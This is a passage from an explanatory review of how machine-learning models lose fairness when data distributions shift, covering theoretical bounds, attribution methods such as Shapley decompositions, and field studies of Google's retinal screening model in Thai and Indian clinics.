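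Both teams changed prevalence by resampling or by construction, which keeps P(X|Y,A) fixed. Their experiments confirm the algebra but can't show how often real changes in prevalence leave P(X|Y,A) fixed.

### Can a model keep demographic parity when prevalence changes?

Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful model generally cannot satisfy demographic parity both before and after a prevalence shift. Write D for TPR − FPR, with r for rural and c for city. Parity before the shift means that the two acceptance rates are equal:

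FPR_r + π_r × D_r = FPR_c + π_c × D_c

Parity after the shift requires the same equation with the new prevalences, π′. The false-positive rates have not changed, so subtracting one equation from the other removes them:

(π′_r − π_r) × D_r = (π′_c − π_c) × D_c

The theorem has two exceptions. One is a useless model, which flags ill and healthy patients equally often, so D is zero in both groups. (If prevalence changed in only one group, the model only has to be useless in that group.) The other is a coincidence in which the changes in prevalence exactly balance. In the example, D is 0.6 in both groups, so prevalence in the city would have to rise by 20 points to balance the 20-point rise in the countryside. Doubling the prevalence in both groups is generally not enough, because the change in percentage points, multiplied by D, has to be the same in both.

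A similar theorem covers predictive parity. The odds that a flag is right equal the group's prevalence odds times TPR/FPR. That ratio stays fixed under this kind of shift, so predictive parity survives only if the shift multiplies the prevalence odds by the same factor in both groups. Equal TPR/FPR ratios alone do not preserve predictive parity, although Asiaee and Aryan list them as a special case. In the example, the ratio is 4 in both groups, but predictive parity still fails because the prevalences now differ.

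An organisation that must meet demographic parity, perhaps for legal reasons, should therefore expect to readjust its model whenever prevalence changes unevenly across groups. Asiaee and Aryan propose a way to do this without outcome data from the deployment population.

### When the patients change as well

All the results for equalized odds so far assume that people with a given outcome look the same as before. In medicine this often fails, because a disease rarely becomes more common without becoming milder or more severe. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* describes a simulation in which people count as ill if an underlying trait exceeds a fixed threshold. Lowering the population's average on that trait makes the disease rarer and leaves a larger share of the remaining cases close to the threshold. As prevalence fell, the test's sensitivity (its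 true-positive rate) fell and its specificity rose, and the two varied by about 30%. A test developed on hospital patients will typically miss a larger share of cases when general practitioners use it for screening.

The village outbreak could instead make rural patients sicker in general, including those without pneumonia. The rural true-positive rate might rise from 0.8 to 0.9 and the false-positive rate from 0.2 to 0.3, so equalized odds would fail by 10 points on each rate. The rural acceptance rate would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60, which widens the demographic parity gap from 12 points to 22, and the PPV would be 0.75 instead of 0.80. The hospital could not determine from the count of pneumonia cases which of the two outbreaks it was facing.

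New recording rules can have a similar effect. If the new US billing rules for sepsis led hospitals to diagnose milder cases, both the number and the mix of patients labeled with sepsis changed, so a sepsis model's error rates would not necessarily stay the same.

Differences in severity also limit what equalized odds can achieve within a single dataset. Parikh and colleagues point out that if ill patients in one group are sicker than those in the other, a model trained to match the two groups' features within each outcome must give the same features to patients of different severity, which hides a real clinical difference.

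In at least one real case, none of the conditions held. Schrouff and colleagues trained a skin-disease model on online consultations from two US states and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The largest accuracy gap between age groups grew from about 1 point to 13. The Colombian patients were older, and three of the 27 disease categories differed in frequency even after adjustment for age and sex. The images also differed between the two datasets for patients with the same condition, age and sex. So P(A), P(Y|A) and P(X|Y,A) had all changed. (Schrouff and colleagues call the change in the images a "covariate shift", but not in the strict sense used here.) The conditions are sufficient but not necessary for a gap to carry over, so their failure meant the gap could widen, not that it had to.

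### Bounds for shifts of limited size

When the exact conditions fail, a developer may still be able to limit how far a gap can move. Chen and colleagues derive such limits, given a maximum size for the shift. For a prevalence shift within two groups, the demographic parity gap obeys

target gap ≤ source gap + B_r × |TPR_r − FPR_r| + B_c × |TPR_c − FPR_c|

where B is the largest change in prevalence that the developer considers possible in each group. If rural prevalence can move by up to 0.2 and city prevalence cannot move at all, the bound is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, exactly the gap that opened in the example. If both can move by 0.2, the bound is 0.24. That would be right if one rose and the other fell, but if both rose by 0.2 the true gap would still be zero. The formula uses the size of each change and ignores its direction, so it overstates the danger when the groups move together.

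For covariate shift, Chen and colleagues measure the shift by importance weights. A chart's weight is how much more common it is among a group's target patients than among its source patients. Without a shift, every weight is 1. The bound is

target gap ≤ source gap + sum over groups of √(acceptance rate × (1 − acceptance rate) × variance of the weights)

The change in a group's acceptance rate equals the covariance, in the source data, between a patient's weight and whether the model flags that patient. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no decision is √(acceptance rate × (1 − acceptance rate)), which is largest when the acceptance rate is one half, so a model that flags about half of a group is potentially the most sensitive.

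In the example, both groups have an initial acceptance rate of 0.38, so the model's decisions have a standard deviation of 0.49 in each group. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, meaning a typical chart becomes about 10% more or less common, the gap can grow by at most 10 points. At a standard deviation of 0.5, the limit is 49 points, too weak to be much use. The true change reaches the limit only if the shift correlates perfectly with the model's decisions and moves the two groups' acceptance rates in opposite directions.

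Equalized odds needs no such bound for prevalence shifts, but it does for covariate shift. For true-positive rates, the paper finds the highest and lowest rate each group could have after the shift, then takes the worst combination.

All these guarantees assume a limit on the size of the shift. Developers cannot tell from source data alone how much prevalence will change next year or how different the patients at another hospital will be. They have to base the limit on past changes, early target data or judgement, and if the real shift is larger, the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantees also depend on the type of shift. Chen and colleagues note that one cannot add the bounds for covariate and label shift to get a bound for a compound shift without information about the distributions in between.

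Chen and colleagues tested how loose the bounds are by applying them to simple versions of the census income models described earlier, using about 1.6 million records. They compared men and women and tried a range of thresholds for each sex. A statistical test suggested that differences between states were closer to covariate shift and changes over time were closer to label shift, so they applied the matching bound to each.

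For changes over time, the demographic parity bound was too high but of the same order of magnitude as the real change. For moves between states, it was useful only for some thresholds. The bound for true-positive rates overestimated the gap, but was tighter for accurate models. The paper shows these comparisons in graphs and does not report how loose the bounds were on average. The team had data from both sides of each shift, so a developer who must guess the size of a shift in advance should expect worse results.

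### Auditing the worst case nearby

The audit in *From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) needs no formula for how the inputs will change. It finds the largest fairness gap that any distribution within a chosen distance δ of the data would produce. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one would have to move people's inputs, on average, to turn one dataset into the other.

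The low-reading thermometers of the earlier example give the basic idea. A small change in the inputs matters only for people close to the model's decision boundary, the line between a flag and no flag. The audit therefore proceeds in two steps:

1. Calculate how far each person's inputs would have to move for the model's decision to flip.
2. Flip the decisions that widen the gap most for the least movement, until the total movement allowed by δ is used up.

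Flipping one decision changes the rate of a small group more than that of a large one, so small groups are harder to protect. In a simplified version in which each person's inputs may move by at most δ, the worst-case gap is no larger than

source gap + (share of people within δ of the boundary) / (share of people in the smaller group)

For error rates, each "group" includes only people with the same outcome, such as rural patients with pneumonia and city patients with pneumonia. If 2% of all patients are within δ of the boundary, the gap can grow by at most 5 points when the smaller group makes up 40% of the data, and by at most 20 points when it makes up 10%.

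The audit by Ehyaei and colleagues lets a person's inputs change but not their group or outcome, so the number of people with each outcome in each group stays fixed. It therefore covers changes in P(X|Y,A), which Asiaee and Aryan rule out, but not the changes in prevalence that they study. However large δ is, the audit doesn't cover the village outbreak. A model could pass the audit for demographic parity and then lose parity when the disease became more common in one group.

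Choosing δ is also harder than choosing a limit on prevalence. Hospital staff can discuss whether the prevalence of pneumonia might rise by 20 percentage points, but a distance of 0.01 has no obvious meaning for patients, and what it represents depends on how the developer scales age, temperature and the other inputs.

Ehyaei and colleagues tested the audit on HELOC, a dataset of applications for home-equity credit. They drew 1,000 cases, trained a model, calculated the worst-case gap with δ = 0.01, and compared it with the gap in the full dataset, repeating this 10,000 times. The worst-case gap was usually larger, as it should be, but the paper shows by how much only in graphs, so a reader cannot easily tell how cautious the audit is. Because the samples came from the full dataset, the experiment tests protection against sampling error, not against a move to new lenders or later years. Measured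 fairness also varied widely between samples of 1,000 cases, so some gaps that seem to appear after deployment may be due to chance.

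## How can a bias be traced to the shift that caused it?

When a model becomes unfair at a new site, the remedy depends on the cause. If the site has more of the patients for whom the model always predicted poorly, a developer can retrain it with more weight on such patients. If patients with the same chart have a different risk at the new site, retraining on old records will work poorly however the developer weights them. To find the cause, a developer has to establish which part of the data changed, how much the change added to the errors, and which patients and variables it involved. Nearly all methods for doing this need outcomes as well as inputs from the new site.

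### Which part of the data changed?

Suppose 14% of patients at the old site have pneumonia and 20% at the new one. The disease may have spread, or the new site's patients may be older. If 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones have pneumonia at both sites, and older patients make up a fifth of patients at the old site and half at the new, then age explains the whole difference. A developer can confirm this by reweighting each site's patients so that half are older, which gives a pneumonia rate of 20% at both sites.

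Schrouff and colleagues, whose skin-disease model appeared in the previous section, turned this idea into a test for each variable in the data:

1. Draw a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Their graph for the skin model has arrows from demographics (A) to disease (Y) and to images (X), and from disease to images.
2. Choose a variable and find its direct causes in the graph. Train a classifier to predict from those causes alone which site a patient comes from, and use its output to weight the patients so that the causes have the same distribution at both sites.
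3. Compare the variable's weighted averages at the two sites with a t-test, and repeat this on many random resamples of the data.
4. If the averages still differ significantly, conclude that the site affects the variable directly and not only through its causes.

Demographics (A) have no causes in this graph, so the team compared them without weights. Images (X) are too complex to average, so the team compared the outputs of a disease classifier trained on source images. A direct effect on A means that the demographics have shifted, and a direct effect on the label Y means that P(Y|A) has changed. A direct effect on X means that P(X|Y,A) has changed, so the equalized odds gap may no longer carry over.

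The team tried the procedure on data where they knew which shifts were present. When they compared the source data with itself, the tests raised false alarms 2% to 8.5% of the time, around the intended 5%. When they removed acne cases until the average acne patient was about ten years older, the tests correctly detected changes in age and disease frequency but none in the images.

### Skin images and intensive care

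The skin model's top three predictions included the right disease about equally often at every age in the US data. It did much worse for older patients in Colombia, and worse still in a second target dataset, from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand.

| Age | US (source) | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% | 81.9% | 87.5% |
| 30–44 | 88.4% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
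| 45–64 | 88.9% | 74.7% | 68.4% |
| 65–89 | 87.8% | 69.0% | 66.2% |
| Largest gap | 1.05 points | 12.86 points | 21.3 points |

These tests produced the earlier finding that ages, disease frequencies and images had all changed in Colombia. The model's accuracy on seborrheic keratosis, a harmless wart-like growth, rose with age in Colombia but not in the US, which suggests that disease frequencies were not the only thing that changed. If they had been, accuracy on a single disease within an age group would have stayed the same. Among women over 65 with this condition, the typical case had three photographs in the US and five in Colombia, so clinics may have differed in how they took pictures, but this comparison covers only 61 US cases and 18 Colombian ones.

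The second case used records from a Boston hospital with separate intensive-care units for different kinds of patients. The team trained a model on 17,641 patients in the general medical, surgical and trauma units to predict from the first 24 hours whether a patient would stay more than three days. They then tested it on 10,442 patients in the two cardiac units. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was about 7 points in both datasets, so a developer who looked only at its size would have seen no change. But the groups ranked differently in the two datasets. Patients aged 45 to 64 were among the groups with lower accuracy in the general units and among those with higher accuracy in the cardiac units.

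Cardiac patients were older and more often male (65% versus 50%). After adjustment for age and sex, five of the 30 recorded long-term conditions still differed in frequency, and treatments differed too. The tests detected no further direct change in lab results, vital signs or the outcome. Schrouff and colleagues think that the reason for admission, which their data did not include, caused most of the differences.

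Schrouff and colleagues then tried an ordinary fairness correction, adjusting the model's predictions to equalize the odds across age groups in the general units. This reduced the accuracy gap in those units from 7 points to 0.8, but in the cardiac units the accuracy gap rose to 11.4 points and the equalized odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.16. A plausible reason is that the correction raised accuracy for patients who were underserved in the general units but already well served in the cardiac ones. They had predicted from the tests that a correction made on the source data would not be guaranteed to work on the target data.

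These tests are better at finding changes than at ruling them out, because they can miss a real change when the sample is small or when two distributions have the same average but different shapes. The weights are also unstable. If the classifier predicts patients' sites with near certainty, a few unusual patients get very large weights, so the team capped the weights at 10, a limit they call arbitrary.

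### How much does each change matter?

A statistically significant change may be harmless. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* that a large shift in a variable need not affect performance, because the model may hardly use that variable. A developer therefore also needs to know how many of the extra errors each change accounts for.

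Write L₀(x) for the model's error rate on source patients with chart x, and L₁(x) for its error rate on target patients with the same chart. The overall error rate is the average of L₀ over source patients' charts before the shift, and the average of L₁ over target patients' charts after it. Adding and subtracting the average of L₀ over target charts splits the increase in two:

target error − source error = [E_target(L₀) − E_source(L₀)] + E_target(L₁ − L₀)

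The first is the *covariate part*, the increase that would have occurred if only the mix of charts had changed. The second is the *outcome part*, the increase that occurred because the same charts now produce more errors. Economists split differences in income and health between groups in much the same way, using a 1973 method called the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition.

To explain a fairness gap, a developer can apply the split to each group and subtract the results. Suppose the pneumonia model errs on 10% of easy charts and 30% of hard ones, and that 20% of both city and rural patients have hard charts. Both groups then have an error rate of 14%. In the target data, the error rate on hard charts rises to 40%, and half of rural patients have hard charts.

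| | City error | Rural error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 14% | 14% | 0 points |
| With the new mix of charts only | 14% | 20% | 6 points |
| With the new error rate on hard charts as well | 16% | 25% | 9 points |

How the 9-point gap divides between the two changes depends on which comes first. If the rural mix changes first, 6 points come from the mix and 3 from the higher error rate on hard charts. If the error rate on hard charts rises first, while both groups still have the same mix, both groups' overall error rates go from 14% to 16% and there is no gap. The change in the rural mix then opens the full 9 points, and none are attributed to the higher error rate. The 3 disputed points exist only because both changes happened. Reversing either change would remove them, so the data alone cannot settle which one is responsible.

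The split suits measures averaged over all patients, such as accuracy, but is of little use for explaining changes in the false-negative rate. Whether a fixed model misses a patient with pneumonia depends only on the patient's chart, so the covariate part accounts for any change in that rate.

### Comparing sites only where their data overlap

The two-part split needs L₀(x) for every chart in the target data, including charts that never occurred in the source. Nobody can measure the model's source error on patients the source never had. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid this problem by comparing L₀ and L₁ only on charts that are reasonably common in both. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of a chart in the source and target, they define a *shared distribution*

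s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

which is high only where both p and q are high. The increase in error then has three parts, one for each step from the source charts to the shared charts, from L₀ to L₁, and from the shared charts to the target charts. Each suggests a different remedy.

| Part | When it is large | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| E_shared(L₀) − E_source(L₀) | The target has more of the cases that were already hard in the source | Reweight the source data and retrain |
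| E_shared(L₁ − L₀) | The same inputs now lead to more errors | Collect target outcomes, or add an input that explains the difference |
| E_target(L₁) − E_shared(L₁) | The model does badly on cases that were rare or absent in the source | Collect data on those cases |

To estimate the parts, a developer trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the two datasets are the same size, the developer weights each case by the classifier's probability that it came from the other dataset. Cases that clearly belong to one dataset therefore count for little.

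The method gives a third answer when applied to each group in the pneumonia example. It splits the 9-point gap into parts of 2.3, 1.2 and 5.5 points. The first and third parts come from the mix, which accounts for 7.8 points, and the second comes from the outcome. The mix accounts for most of the gap in every answer, so a developer can rely on that finding, but the exact shares depend on the convention used.

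Cai and colleagues tested the method on the task of predicting whether a person has a job, using demographic facts from census data. A model trained in West Virginia was right 70% of the time there and 61% in Maryland. The three parts of the drop were 0.8, 6.3 and 1.4 points, with standard errors of 0.7, 1.0 and 0.7. The second part, about three quarters of the drop, was an outcome shift, meaning that people with the same recorded facts had different chances of having a job in the two states.

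The team had arranged this by leaving education out of the inputs, knowing that it affects employment and that Marylanders tend to have more of it. When they added education and retrained on West Virginia data, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. The example shows that the method can detect a missing input, and that adding one can improve accuracy without new data from the target state. But the method did not identify education as the missing input, so a developer who didn't already suspect it would have had to work that out from knowledge of the job market.

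Two further experiments changed the ages in the training data. In the first, a model trained only on people aged 25 or under lost 17 points on the general population, almost all of it in the third part. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy on that population from 66% to 73%. In the second, the training data included older people but had too many young ones, and the first part of the loss was 2.0 points and the third 5.2. Reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%, even though the third part was larger, which according to the table would have called for new data. This result supports the warning by Cai and colleagues that the division between the first and third parts can be somewhat arbitrary.

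The method can also show why a remedy fails. On satellite images from later years, an ordinary land-use classifier lost about 7 points of accuracy, nearly all of it from changes in the mix of image features. The team then examined a model trained with DANN to make features from the two periods indistinguishable. The covariate parts of the loss fell from 7.4 points to 1.7, but the outcome part rose from zero to 5.3. The features looked more alike across the two periods, but the same features now went with different kinds of land use, so the total loss hardly changed.

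The method can't be used if source and target have no cases in common, because there is then no shared distribution. If they have few, it compares the sites on a small and perhaps atypical set of people. Small groups are especially at risk of this, since each group needs enough overlap of its own. The method also doesn't apply directly to the error rate of whichever group is worst off, because it explains averages.

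### Which patients does the shift hurt most?

A shift may hurt groups that the developer didn't think to compare. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called SHIFT that searches for these groups. The user first sets the smallest subgroup that matters, say 5% of patients, and the largest acceptable rise in errors, say 5 points.

The first stage looks for any subgroup above the minimum size in which a covariate or outcome shift has raised errors by more than the limit. For outcome shifts, SHIFT uses part of the data to train models that predict the error rate for each kind of patient at each site. It selects the kinds of patient whose predicted error rate rises by more than the limit, then tests on the rest of the data whether the rate rose that much. The test needs separate data because a search through many subgroups is likely to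 find some that did badly by chance.

If the first stage finds a subgroup, the second looks for the variables responsible. For each candidate set of variables, SHIFT tests whether a shift in those variables alone could explain the rise in errors in every subgroup, to within the same limit. It rejects the sets that clearly could not and reports the others as possible explanations. With little data, the test rejects few candidates, so a long list of possible causes may only reflect a small sample.

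Singh and colleagues tried SHIFT on a model that predicts who has public health insurance, trained on 3,166 people in Nebraska and applied to 12,000 in Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7 points on average and by 19.4 points in a subgroup that made up half of the Louisiana data. Shifts in demographic variables could explain both the covariate and the outcome part of the drop. The team then compared full retraining with a targeted update that used only the demographic variables and changed the model only for that subgroup. They measured each model's AUROC as a percentage.

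| | Everyone | Subgroup hurt by the original model | Subgroup hurt by full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.2 | 59.0 | – |
| Full retraining | 73.0 | 67.3 | 41.8 |
| Targeted update | 74.8 | 67.7 | 66.4 |

The targeted update scored highest in every column, but its lead in the first two is weak evidence because the confidence intervals are 2 to 4 points either way. The last column shows a larger difference. Full retraining helped most people but made predictions worse than chance for some. That comparison is skewed towards the targeted update because the team chose the subgroup for its poor results after full retraining. The intervals are also very wide (25 to 59 and 47 to 84).

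The second test involved a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital after discharge. When the model moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which treats many poor and uninsured patients, its accuracy fell by 6.1 points overall and by 15.4 points in one subgroup. The patient's number of emergency visits was the leading explanation for both the covariate shift and the outcome shift. When the same variable explains both, its meaning may have changed, and the team found that the two hospitals had extracted the visit counts differently. After they corrected this, the covariate test no longer found a significantly harmed subgroup. Retraining the model instead would have adapted it to the data error.

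SHIFT defines its subgroups by the model's inputs, so a harmed subgroup may include people of different sexes, races and incomes. To determine whether the harm amounts to bias against a particular group, the developer has to check who belongs to the subgroup.

In simulations with 8,000 cases from each site, SHIFT detected a harmful covariate shift in a subgroup 94% of the time but a harmful outcome shift only 56% of the time. The standard tests in the comparison did worse on both. If SHIFT finds nothing in data from a few hundred patients, that is therefore only weak evidence that no harmful shift occurred.

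### Dividing the harm among several causes

Real shifts usually have several causes, and each cause's share of the gap can depend on the order in which we consider them, as in the pneumonia example. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) averages each cause's share over every order. This average is the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. In the pneumonia example, the mix accounts for 6 points of the gap in one order and 9 in the other, so its Shapley value is 7.5. The outcome accounts for 3 points and 0 points in those orders, so its Shapley value is 1.5.

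The "players" in their method are the mechanisms in a causal graph, each of which generates one variable from its direct causes. For every combination of mechanisms, the method reweights source cases to estimate how well the model would perform if those mechanisms had changed to their target form and the rest had stayed the same. A mechanism's share is the average change in performance when it is added to a combination. The shares add up to the total change. A mechanism that hasn't changed gets zero, and one whose change helped the model gets a share opposite in sign to those that hurt it. Ten mechanisms require 1,024 combinations, so larger graphs need approximations.

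Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths using intensive-care records from four Midwestern hospitals, then tested it on only 250 patients from four Southern ones. They had removed some older patients from the Midwestern data, so they knew age should matter. The model's Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this (29.5%) to age. Including more older Midwestern patients in the training data improved the score in the South by 10.8% and worked better than adding the 250 Southern patients or training on them alone. The test shows that the method can find a large, planted shift in a small sample, but the team could not independently check the shares the method attributed to other causes.

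After averaging, the attribution no longer depends on order, but it still depends on the causal graph. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a model predicts Y as a fixed multiple of X. In one case, Y causes X and the average of Y rises. In the other, X causes Y and the average of X rises by the same amount. The model's error increases equally in both cases, but it should be attributed to the change in Y in the first and the change in X in the second. As they note, the direction of causation generally can't be determined from observational data, so the graph has to come from outside knowledge.

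Experts can disagree about the causal graph even for similar data. For microscope images of possible tumours, Zhang and colleagues drew the arrow from image to label, because pathologists assign the label by looking at the image. They then attributed most of the loss of accuracy between hospitals to changes in the images. Schrouff and colleagues drew the arrow from disease to image, treating the labels in their skin data as a good stand-in for the true disease. Both choices are defensible but lead to different tests, so it is worth repeating the analysis with the other graph to see whether the conclusion holds.

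Feng and colleagues' method needs only a division of the inputs into two sets, such as demographics and the diagnoses that may depend on them. It splits the change in performance into parts due to shifts in the first set, in the second set given the first, and in the outcome given both. For the last two parts, it also estimates how much of the variation in performance changes between kinds of patients each variable explains. It gives confidence intervals for its estimates. However, the developer must guess what a shift in one variable alone would look like, and the guess may be wrong.

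### Explaining a change in predictions

Outcomes can take months or years to arrive, but predictions are available at once. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou et al., 2026) explains why a model's average prediction has changed, such as why a bank's model now approves more loans. It describes the change in the population using a few proportions, such as the share of applicants who have a job and the share of employed applicants who earn less than $50,000. Shapley values then divide the change in the average prediction among these proportions. In the paper's loan example, the largest cause of the rise was that a smaller share of employed applicants earned less than $50,000.

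The proportions come from a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions. If the model is a tree, its questions explain the change completely. If the model is a collection of trees, ShapShift uses the tree that leaves the least unexplained. If the model is a neural network, ShapShift grows a new tree. Over 250 shifts between US states and years, with trees of eight end points, the unexplained part averaged less than 6% for every type of model.

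A nearly complete explanation may not be the only one. Across 100 trees that predicted whether breast tumours were malignant, the share left unexplained ranged from 0.4% to 31.2%. Two trees that leave almost equally small shares unexplained might use different questions.

Bewley and colleagues studied overall averages, but a developer could run the same analysis for each group to see why a demographic parity gap had changed. The analysis would not show whether the new predictions were right. If a model approves fewer rural applicants because rural incomes have fallen, ShapShift can identify the fall in income, but only later repayments will show whether the model judged those applicants correctly.

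### Gaps that even the best model would have

All these methods look for the cause of a change in performance. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that a gap these methods explain is not necessarily a defect of the model. Some cases are uncertain for any model, and some groups can have more of them than others.

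Suppose 10% of patients with easy charts and 60% of those with hard charts have pneumonia, and a model estimates both risks exactly. It flags only the patients with hard charts, so it errs on 10% of easy charts and 40% of hard ones. No model with the same inputs could make fewer errors. Yet if 20% of city patients and 50% of rural patients have hard charts, the error rates are 16% and 25%, the same 9-point gap as in the target data above. Making the two rates equal would require avoidable errors on city patients.

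To check for this, Pfohl and colleagues recommend comparing each group with the whole population after weighting the population to match the group. Here, weighting the whole population to the rural mix of charts gives an error rate of 25%, the same as the rural rate, so the mix explains the gap. They prove that, if the model does not use the group, matching on inputs is enough when the groups differ only in their inputs, and matching on the outcome is enough when they differ only in how common the outcome is. In the other cases they studied, neither works in general, but matching on the risk score works if the model gives the members of each group their true risks.

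The check gave different results on two census tasks, both comparing racial and ethnic groups. For predicting income, differences in inputs explained much of the gap in performance, and adding a person's group to the inputs improved predictions only slightly. For predicting public health insurance, inputs generally did not explain the gaps, and adding the group improved predictions for nearly every group. People with the same recorded inputs therefore had different chances of having public insurance depending on their group, possibly because the data lacked some important fact about them.

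The check can also fail to flag a bad model. If the model ignores the group and the outcome depends only on the inputs, matching on inputs removes the gap however poor the model is. For example, a model might err on 40% of hard charts because its developers collected too few of them, while a better model would err on 15%. Rural patients would suffer most, but the weighted comparison would still show no difference. Pfohl and colleagues therefore want the check used alongside ordinary results for each group. A developer can also test whether a model trained on more hard charts does better.

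A gap isn't acceptable just because no model could close it with the present inputs. If rural charts are hard to predict from because rural clinics have old X-ray machines, the hospital can buy new ones. Pfohl and colleagues limit their argument to settings where accurate prediction for every group serves fairness, and they do not settle whether it does in a given case.

The argument also requires data that represent the population. If rural clinics record only the patients they consider ill enough to send to hospital, a model could predict outcomes perfectly in the records and still be wrong about rural patients in general. When selection depends on both the outcome and either the inputs or the group, tests on the recorded data cannot reveal the problem unless the developer knows how patients entered the records.

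## How can designers anticipate shifts by studying users?

Designers can foresee many shifts by studying the people who will use a system and the places where they work. The methods in the previous section need data from the new site, but a designer can visit a clinic before the model has scored anyone there. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, describes *user-centred design* as involving future users early in development, learning what they need, expect and value, and testing prototypes with them throughout. *Participatory design* also gives users, and often patients, a say in decisions. *Critical conversations* (2025) describes a scale by Delgado and colleagues that runs from consulting people to including them, collaborating with them and letting them own the project. Delgado and colleagues say that developers currently mostly consult.

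A dataset contains only what somebody recorded. It usually leaves out the photograph a nurse deleted, the length of the queue and the people who never reached the clinic. Suppose the hospital in the pneumonia example plans to use its model in the rural clinics it has taken over. A few days of interviews and observation there might lead a designer to these predictions:

| What the designer learns | Predicted shift | Group at risk | Test |
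|---|---|---|---|
| Rural clinics use old portable X-ray machines | Patients with the same disease have different-looking X-rays, so P(X\|Y,A) changes | Rural patients | Compare error rates on X-rays from both kinds of machine |
| Nurses skip the blood oxygen reading when the queue is long | More records lack an input | Patients at busy clinics | Delete the reading from test records and count the extra misses in each group |
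| Farm workers come in only when they are very ill | Pneumonia is more common and more severe among those who arrive | Farm workers | Check calibration, and measure errors on mild and severe cases separately |
| Many patients are seasonal migrants, who hardly appear in the city's records | The shares of the groups, P(A), change | Migrants | Collect more of their records before estimating error rates |

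Each prediction may be wrong, or the shift may be real but harmless, so the designer still has to run the test.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

The best-known field study of this kind concerned diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness if it is not caught early. Thailand's health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year, but the country had only about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and an answer could take ten weeks. A Google model detected the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle give a result within ten minutes, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in *MIT Technology Review*.

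*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor et al., 2020) describes what happened when nurses used a Google model. Over eight months, the researchers regularly visited 11 clinics to interview nurses and watch them screen patients. Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any image below a quality threshold. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the model rejected more than a fifth of the images.

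Patients whose images the model rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they thought a rejected picture showed no disease, and they sometimes lost time retaking or editing it. The system also had to upload every image for processing, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

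The study's original protocol was to refer every patient with a rejected image to an ophthalmologist. After seeing the effects, the team had eye specialists first review the image alongside the patient's medical records. Beede writes that this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety, but gives no figures. The rejection rate is also an average over all patients, so it doesn't show whether one group had images rejected more often than another.

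An ordinary accuracy test would have missed most of this. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening disease among 7,651 Thai patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 review by Tran, Estevez and colleagues, reports that the model classified too many images as unreadable in the same trial. Specialists who re-read referred images thought only 64% (387 of 602) needed referral, and a second panel put the share at 58% (236 of 409).

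### What later deployments found

Google's system later screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared its grades with those of US ophthalmologists for a random sample of 4,537 patients from 45 sites. The system caught 97.0% of severe cases and correctly cleared 96.4% of the other patients. It graded four severe cases as moderate, which was still enough for a referral.

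These figures cover only readable photographs, and the model rejected 20.9% of the sample. It rejected 32.5% of images from patients over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger patients. People over 60 made up a third of the sample but just over half of the rejections. The gap between men and women was much smaller (22.2% and 19.5%). Brant and colleagues suggest that older people more often have cloudy lenses or pupils that do not open fully. The ophthalmologists, who found 13.1% of the images unreadable, also had more trouble reading older patients' images, so the model's strictness explains only part of the problem.

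Small changes in procedure can help. In one US study that Tran and colleagues describe, staff at primary-care clinics, most of whom had never photographed an eye, got usable images from 90% of patients on the first attempt. After they used eye drops to widen the remaining patients' pupils, the share rose to 97%, compared with 98% at specialist eye clinics. A German practice used light-tight fabric to keep stray light out of its pictures. But in a Taiwanese hospital, a trained technician working in a dark room got usable images only 69% of the time.

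To reach people whom retinal screening had missed, New Zealand's health service ran a pilot for Pacific communities that took mobile cameras to seven local practices and trained lay health workers to use them. Dobson, Jin and Whittaker (2026) report in *Implementation of artificial intelligence in healthcare in Aotearoa New Zealand* that the workers needed several weeks of on-site support before they felt confident taking pictures good enough for the AI. Tests on existing images also raised doubts about how well the AI tools handled differences in retinal pigmentation, even though one tool's developers had used New Zealand data. The article gives no error rates, so the size of that problem is unknown.

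### From an interview to a stress test

Suppose a nurse tells a designer that the screening room has no blinds. On bright afternoons patients' pupils shrink and the photographs come out dark, "especially with the older ones". The designer predicts a change in P(X|Y,A), with diseased eyes looking darker than in the source data, and expects it to affect people over 60 most. A stress test could go as follows:

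1. Take photographs in the room on several afternoons and measure how much darker they are than the source images, separately for older and younger patients.
2. Darken copies of source test images, whose diagnoses are known, by the same amounts.
3. Run the model on the originals and the copies. For each age group, count the images it rejects and the cases it misses among the rest.
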